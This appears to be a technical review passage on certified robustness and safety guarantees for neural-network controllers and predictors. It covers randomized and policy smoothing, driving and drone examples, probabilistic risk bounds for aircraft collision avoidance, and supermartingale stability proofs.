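Averaging the outputs over many noisy copies of an input gives no useful guarantee if the outputs are unbounded. Suppose a network returns 0 on 99.9% of the copies and 1,000 on the rest, so the average is 1. A perturbation of half a standard deviation (σ/2) can raise the share of bad copies from 0.1% to 0.48%, which raises the average to 4.8. If the bad output were a million, the average would rise by thousands, but the median would still be 0.

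Chiang and colleagues therefore return the median. For any number y, "is the output at most y?" is a classification with two answers, so the ordinary theorem limits how much a perturbation can change the share of copies that answer yes. If the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original outputs:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

For ε = σ/2 these are the 31st and 69th percentiles, and for ε = σ they are the 16th and 84th. The certified range is wider when the network's answers vary more across the noisy copies. The method works with any detector and needs no retraining. Chiang and colleagues describe it as the first certified defence of this kind for object detection. Like the certificate for classes, this certificate covers one input at a time.

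### From a certified range to a stable vehicle

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) connected these certificates to a controller. The vehicle uses camera images, which an attacker alters, to judge how well its tyres grip the road. An adaptive controller then takes a range of possible grip values and sets the speed and steering to keep the vehicle near the centre of its lane for any value in that range.

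They point out that "not all errors are equally consequential". Mistaking a sunny road for a wet one only makes the vehicle slower, while mistaking snow for sunshine could make it crash. They therefore list, for each label, the labels that would be safe to return instead. The certified radius uses the usual multiclass smoothing formula, with the strongest unsafe class in place of the strongest rival. Suppose an image gets 60% of its votes for light rain, 35% for heavy rain and 5% for sunshine. The ordinary radius is 0.32σ, because heavy rain is the strongest rival. But heavy rain is a safe answer, so sunshine takes its place in the formula and the radius grows to 0.95σ.

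The safe list depends on the label the system gives the clean image, and that label may be wrong. Every label is a safe replacement for "sunny", so a snowy road that the classifier mistakes for a sunny one would get an unlimited radius. The theorem assumes that the clean prediction is right, which rules out this case. The classifiers were right on 94% to 99% of unattacked images.

The proof also has a gap. The controller's guarantee requires a range that contains the true grip. In the experiments, light rain corresponds to 60,000 to 80,000 newtons per radian and heavy rain to 40,000 to 60,000. If an attack changes "light rain" to "heavy rain", the new label is safe by the paper's definition, but its range excludes nearly every possible true value. A slower vehicle is probably still stable, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Including the grip values of every label that the new one could safely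 replace would close the gap, but it would also widen the range the controller has to handle.

Yang and colleagues also built a version that predicts the grip as a number and uses the percentile range. If the prediction on the clean image is within β of the truth, they set the lower limit to the smaller of the low percentile and the median minus β, and the upper limit to the larger of the high percentile and the median plus β. This works when the range is calculated from the clean image, but a vehicle under attack has only the changed one. Suppose β is 5,000, and the changed image gives a median of 80,000 and a low percentile of 70,000. The published lower limit is then 70,000, but the clean median could be 70,000 and the true grip 65,000. Subtracting β from the low percentile and adding it to the high one fixes this.

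They tested both versions on images from a driving simulator and two collections of real road images. These are the results for attacks meant to make the vehicle drive too fast, using the paper's measure of instability, where zero means stable:

| Images | Classifier, unprotected | Classifier, best smoothing | Numerical prediction, unprotected | Numerical prediction, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
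| Carla (simulator) | 200 | 6.4 | 200 | 0 |
| RTK | 37.5 | 19.0 | 200 | 0 |
| RobotCar | 61.5 | 6.8 | 200 | 0 |

The instability that remains with the smoothed classifier doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attacks were presumably larger than the certified radii. The paper reports an attack strength of 255, without a unit, and radii between about 0.6 and 2.3. The numerical version stayed stable but was slower, with a permitted speed of about 16 with or without an attack, compared with about 28 for the classifier version (again without a unit).

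This design avoids adding up a separate risk of failure for each step, because the controller tolerates any grip value in the range at any time. It still needs a correct range for every image, so sampling errors accumulate. The design also limits the harm that network errors can cause, because the camera affects only the grip estimate and the vehicle gets its position from other measurements that the attacker can't change.

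### Certifying the result of a whole run

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certified the outcome of a run instead of its individual steps. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a policy is its rule for choosing actions. The attacker can change every observation, subject to a budget B for the whole run:

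√( ‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ) ≤ B,

where ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the changes to successive observations.

A certificate for each step would be a poor defence against such an attacker. With B = 1 and 100 steps, the attacker can spread the attack evenly, changing each observation by 0.1, or use the whole budget at one decisive moment, such as when the ball reaches the agent's paddle in the video game Pong. If even one action lacks a certificate, the certificates for the others no longer guarantee the final score.

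The theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not cover an attacker who adapts during a run, even if the whole run is treated as a single long input with Gaussian noise added to every observation. Its proof compares two Gaussian distributions that are identical except that one is shifted by a fixed perturbation. During a run, however, the attacker can watch the agent's first action, infer something about the noise in the first observation, and choose the second perturbation accordingly. For example, the attacker might raise the second observation whenever the first noise value was positive and lower it whenever that value was negative. This moves half of the distribution up and the other half down, so the result is no longer the shifted Gaussian that the proof requires.

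Kumar and colleagues proved that the familiar bound survives anyway:

1. An attacker who acts at random does no better than one who follows the best fixed rule, so it is enough to consider fixed rules.
2. Once everything before the last perturbation has happened, that perturbation is a fixed vector. The remaining problem is the ordinary Gaussian one, in which only the perturbation's length matters and not its direction.
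3. The last perturbation's share of the budget can therefore move to the step before it without making the worst case any milder. Repeating this from the end of the run to the beginning puts the whole budget into one number in the first observation.
4. The two distributions now differ by a plain shift of size B, to which the Neyman–Pearson argument applies.

If the agent succeeds with probability p when it adds its own noise and nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget

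Pr[ success ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

With p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of success is 87% for B = σ/2 and 74% for B = σ. "Success" can mean any outcome of the run, such as a score above some threshold or the absence of a crash, so the guarantee allows individual actions to change. For a score, Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to every threshold and combine the results into a lower limit on the average total reward.

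The agent draws one noise sample per observation and acts on it without voting, so it needs almost no extra computation during a run. The repeated sampling for the certificate happens beforehand, in simulated runs. If 10,000 simulated runs passed without a crash, the crash probability without an attack would be below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Under an attack with B = σ, the guaranteed limit would be about 0.75%, 25 times higher.

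Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks with 10,000 runs each. Each observation has four measurements in Cartpole and two in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Pong and Freeway are video games with images of 84 by 84 pixels. The action in Mountain Car, the car's acceleration, is continuous, which earlier certificates for individual actions couldn't handle. On Cartpole and a one-point version of Pong, the certified average score under any attack within the budget was higher than the score an unprotected agent achieved under an actual attack. Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificate allowed, though Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificate was loose or their attack was weak.

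The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 points. The proof has to allow for an environment in which one early perturbation ruins all later rewards, but in Pong each point is nearly independent of the ones before it. An attacker needs a budget √21 ≈ 4.6 times as large to do the same damage to 21 points as to one. The agent would need noise 4.6 times as strong to keep the same guarantee, and it can't play well with that much noise. The certificate avoids the sum over steps, but it still gets weaker over long runs.

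The theorem assumes only that the simulated runs match reality, and otherwise places no conditions on how the environment behaves. It covers attacks on observations but not changes in the environment itself, such as a slippery floor missing from the simulation. Its guarantee is also an average over the starting states used in those runs, so the agent could do badly from a rare one.

*CROP* (2021) certifies both individual actions and total reward. For actions, it smooths the Q-function, the agent's estimate of how much reward each action will bring. For total reward, one method smooths the whole run, and another smooths locally and searches adaptively for a tighter bound. Such a search can naturally handle actions that lack a certificate by following each possible action to see where it leads. It can also take a lot of computation, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps make about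 a million paths. Wu, Li and colleagues used CROP to compare existing training methods on two Atari games, a highway driving task and CartPole.

### Predicting what other drivers will do

An automated car also has to predict where other vehicles will go, and another driver could move in a way that misleads it. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged the predictions from 20 noisy copies of a vehicle's recent path. They compared adding noise to the vehicle's positions with adding it to control inputs such as acceleration. Noise in the control inputs carries over from one moment to the next, so it produces smooth paths that a real vehicle could follow.

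The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and true positions. The attacker could shift the observed path by up to 1 metre, and each row uses the smoothing with the lowest error under that attack.

| Prediction model and data | No smoothing, no attack | No smoothing, attack | Smoothing, no attack | Smoothing, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 6.34 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
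| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 2.06 | 0.47 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 2.95 | 1.16 | 1.43 |

The benefit of smoothing ranges from very large to almost nothing. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing only marginally reduces accuracy when there is no attack, but in the first row the error is four times as large with smoothing. They measured errors under one type of attack and computed no certificates. Their paper leaves for later work whether certified ranges would be narrow enough to be useful.

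Averaging has another problem when there are several sensible answers. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, averaging the two paths steers it into the obstacle. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, therefore sort the outputs from the noisy copies into clusters, discard the extreme values in each cluster and average the rest. The system picks one cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely. The certificate consists of a box around most of each cluster and a minimum probability that the output lands in one of the boxes, which holds for every perturbation up to a given ℓ2 size.

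In a test with 200 left turns from a driving simulator, a car drove on if it was more than 95% sure that the other driver would wait. Both cars drove on in 2.5% of cases with clustering, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with averaging that discards extremes. Clustering makes the car more cautious, and a car that never drove on would score 0%, so these figures don't measure how often the car waited unnecessarily. In one set of 100 simulated drone flights, the original controller crashed 36 times, the version without clusters 41 times and the clustered version 10 times, which is 76% fewer than without clusters. The abstract gives a 90% reduction, which may refer to an average over repeated simulations.

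Figueiredo and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the drone controller's output at each step, not to the whole flight. A minimum probability of 99% per step would guarantee nothing for a flight of 100 steps, and an output that falls within a box of values doesn't by itself mean that the drone misses the obstacle. The proof also requires the same division into clusters for every input within the certified distance. A drone that forms its clusters from the input it receives doesn't automatically meet this condition, because an attacker can change that input.

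### Starting from the dynamics

Other methods begin with a model of how the system moves and calculate the probability of an accident directly. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) did this for aircraft collision avoidance. (The lead author is Sydney Katz of Stanford, not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) *Reluplex* could prove that a network gives sensible advice in a given situation, but not that following the advice keeps the aircraft apart.

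Their networks are loosely modelled on the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu. They have four inputs: the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. There are nine possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a steep climb or descent, and a separate network for each possible previous advisory. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

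The calculation treats the encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. It has three parts:

1. Divide the possible states into small boxes, called cells. A network verifier finds every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere in a cell. If there is more than one, split the cell and try again, down to a minimum size.
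2. For each piece of advice, list the possible accelerations of both aircraft, their probabilities and the cells they could lead to.
3. Work backwards from the near collisions, which have a probability of 1. The risk of a cell c is

Risk(c) = the maximum over possible advice of Σᵢ pᵢ · (the highest risk among the cells that outcome i could reach).

Suppose a piece of advice has three equally likely outcomes, and the riskiest cells they could reach have risks of 6%, 3% and 0%. The advice then has a risk of 3%, the average of the three. If the network might give other advice in the same cell with a risk of 5%, the cell is assigned the higher risk, 5%. Because the calculation takes the worst case each time, the result can overstate the true risk but never understate it, given the model of the aircraft. Unlike a sum of violation probabilities, it does not count changed advice that leads to no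 collision.

Overestimating the risk can make the bound useless. In a simplified version where the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second, the first upper bound on the risk was 100% at 40 seconds before the aircraft are close. Katz and colleagues then split cells wherever the possible next cells had very different risks, which lowered the bound to 3.05%. When they also split cells where different advice led to different risks, it fell to 2.68%. The final division had 12 million cells, compared with 236 million if every cell were the smallest size.

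For the full problem, the risk of a near collision was at most 4.73% when both aircraft started in level flight and 6.05% from the worst starting state. These bounds are for the most dangerous starting positions, not an average encounter, and took about ten days to calculate on nine processor cores. The bounds closely followed estimates from 1,000 simulated flights per starting point, which were somewhat lower but had no guarantee. The method also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated.

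The model has its own assumptions about noise. Each second, the other aircraft accelerates up, accelerates down or keeps its speed, with equal probability. After an instruction to climb or descend, the aircraft with the network accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Each of these choices depends only on the current state. But a pilot who misunderstands an instruction may accelerate in the wrong direction for ten seconds, which has a probability of only 1 in 10 million under the model. Adding "the pilot has misunderstood" to the state could represent this, but would roughly double the number of cells.

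The approach also requires that the network receive the state without sensor error and that each action have a finite number of outcomes. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so Katz and colleagues rule out controllers that take images as input.

### Proving that a system settles down

A limit on the risk over 40 seconds leaves open what happens to a system that runs indefinitely. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, prove that a system with random disturbances almost surely settles into a stable region, which means with a probability of 1. They do this with a ranking supermartingale, a function V that is never negative and falls by at least some fixed amount on average at each step outside the region:

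average of V(next state) ≤ V(current state) − c.

For example, suppose a controller turns the state x into 0.8x + w, where w is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target region is all states from −5 to 5. Let V be the distance from zero. For x ≥ 5, the average next distance is 0.8x, so V falls on average by 0.2x, which is at least 1. The same holds for x ≤ −5 by symmetry. Once inside the region, the state can't leave, because its next distance from zero is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5.

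From x = 30, V can fall by at most 30, so the system needs at most 30 steps on average to arrive. The chance that it needs more than 300 steps is at most 10%. A worst-case proof would fail here because, if every coin toss gave +1, the state would approach 5 forever without crossing it. However, an endless run of +1s has probability zero.

For a real system, V is hard to find by hand, so Lechner and colleagues train a neural network to represent it. They tested the method on nonlinear control tasks with neural network controllers. They write that earlier proofs for random systems covered only special kinds of randomness or made assumptions that ruled out such controllers, and that theirs is the first to bound how long the system takes to settle.

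This kind of certificate has no sum over steps, so it doesn't weaken as the run gets longer. But V has to fall at every state outside the region, including states that never came up in training. One way to check this is to test a grid of states and allow for how much V can change between them. With four inputs and 100 points per input, that takes 100 million tests. The average in the condition also depends on the distribution of the disturbance at each state. If the disturbance persists from one step to the next, its current value has to be part of the state.

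### Which disturbances remain uncovered

The smoothing methods and the methods based on dynamics cover different disturbances.

| Method | What it guarantees | Disturbance covered | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | A range for one output | Attack on one input | Limited ℓ2 size |
| Yang and colleagues | Stable steering | Attack on camera images | The camera affects only the grip estimate |
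| Kumar and colleagues | Average reward of a run | Adaptive attack on observations | One ℓ2 budget for the whole run |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | A likely set of outputs at one step | Attack on one input | Limited ℓ2 size |
| Katz and colleagues | Maximum risk of a near collision | Random accelerations | Known probabilities, exact observations |
| Lechner and colleagues | Settling with probability 1 | Random disturbances in the dynamics | The average fall must hold at every state outside the region |

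Some combinations look possible. Suppose the altitude reading in the collision-avoidance system can be wrong by up to 50 feet. One could extend each cell by 50 feet in both directions before using the verifier to find which advice the network could give there. The calculation already assumes the worst advice at every step, so the limit on the risk would hold for every pattern of altitude errors up to 50 feet, including errors that persist or that an attacker chooses. The limit would rise, however, because any cell within 50 feet of a point where the advice changes would keep several possible pieces of advice, however finely one splits it.
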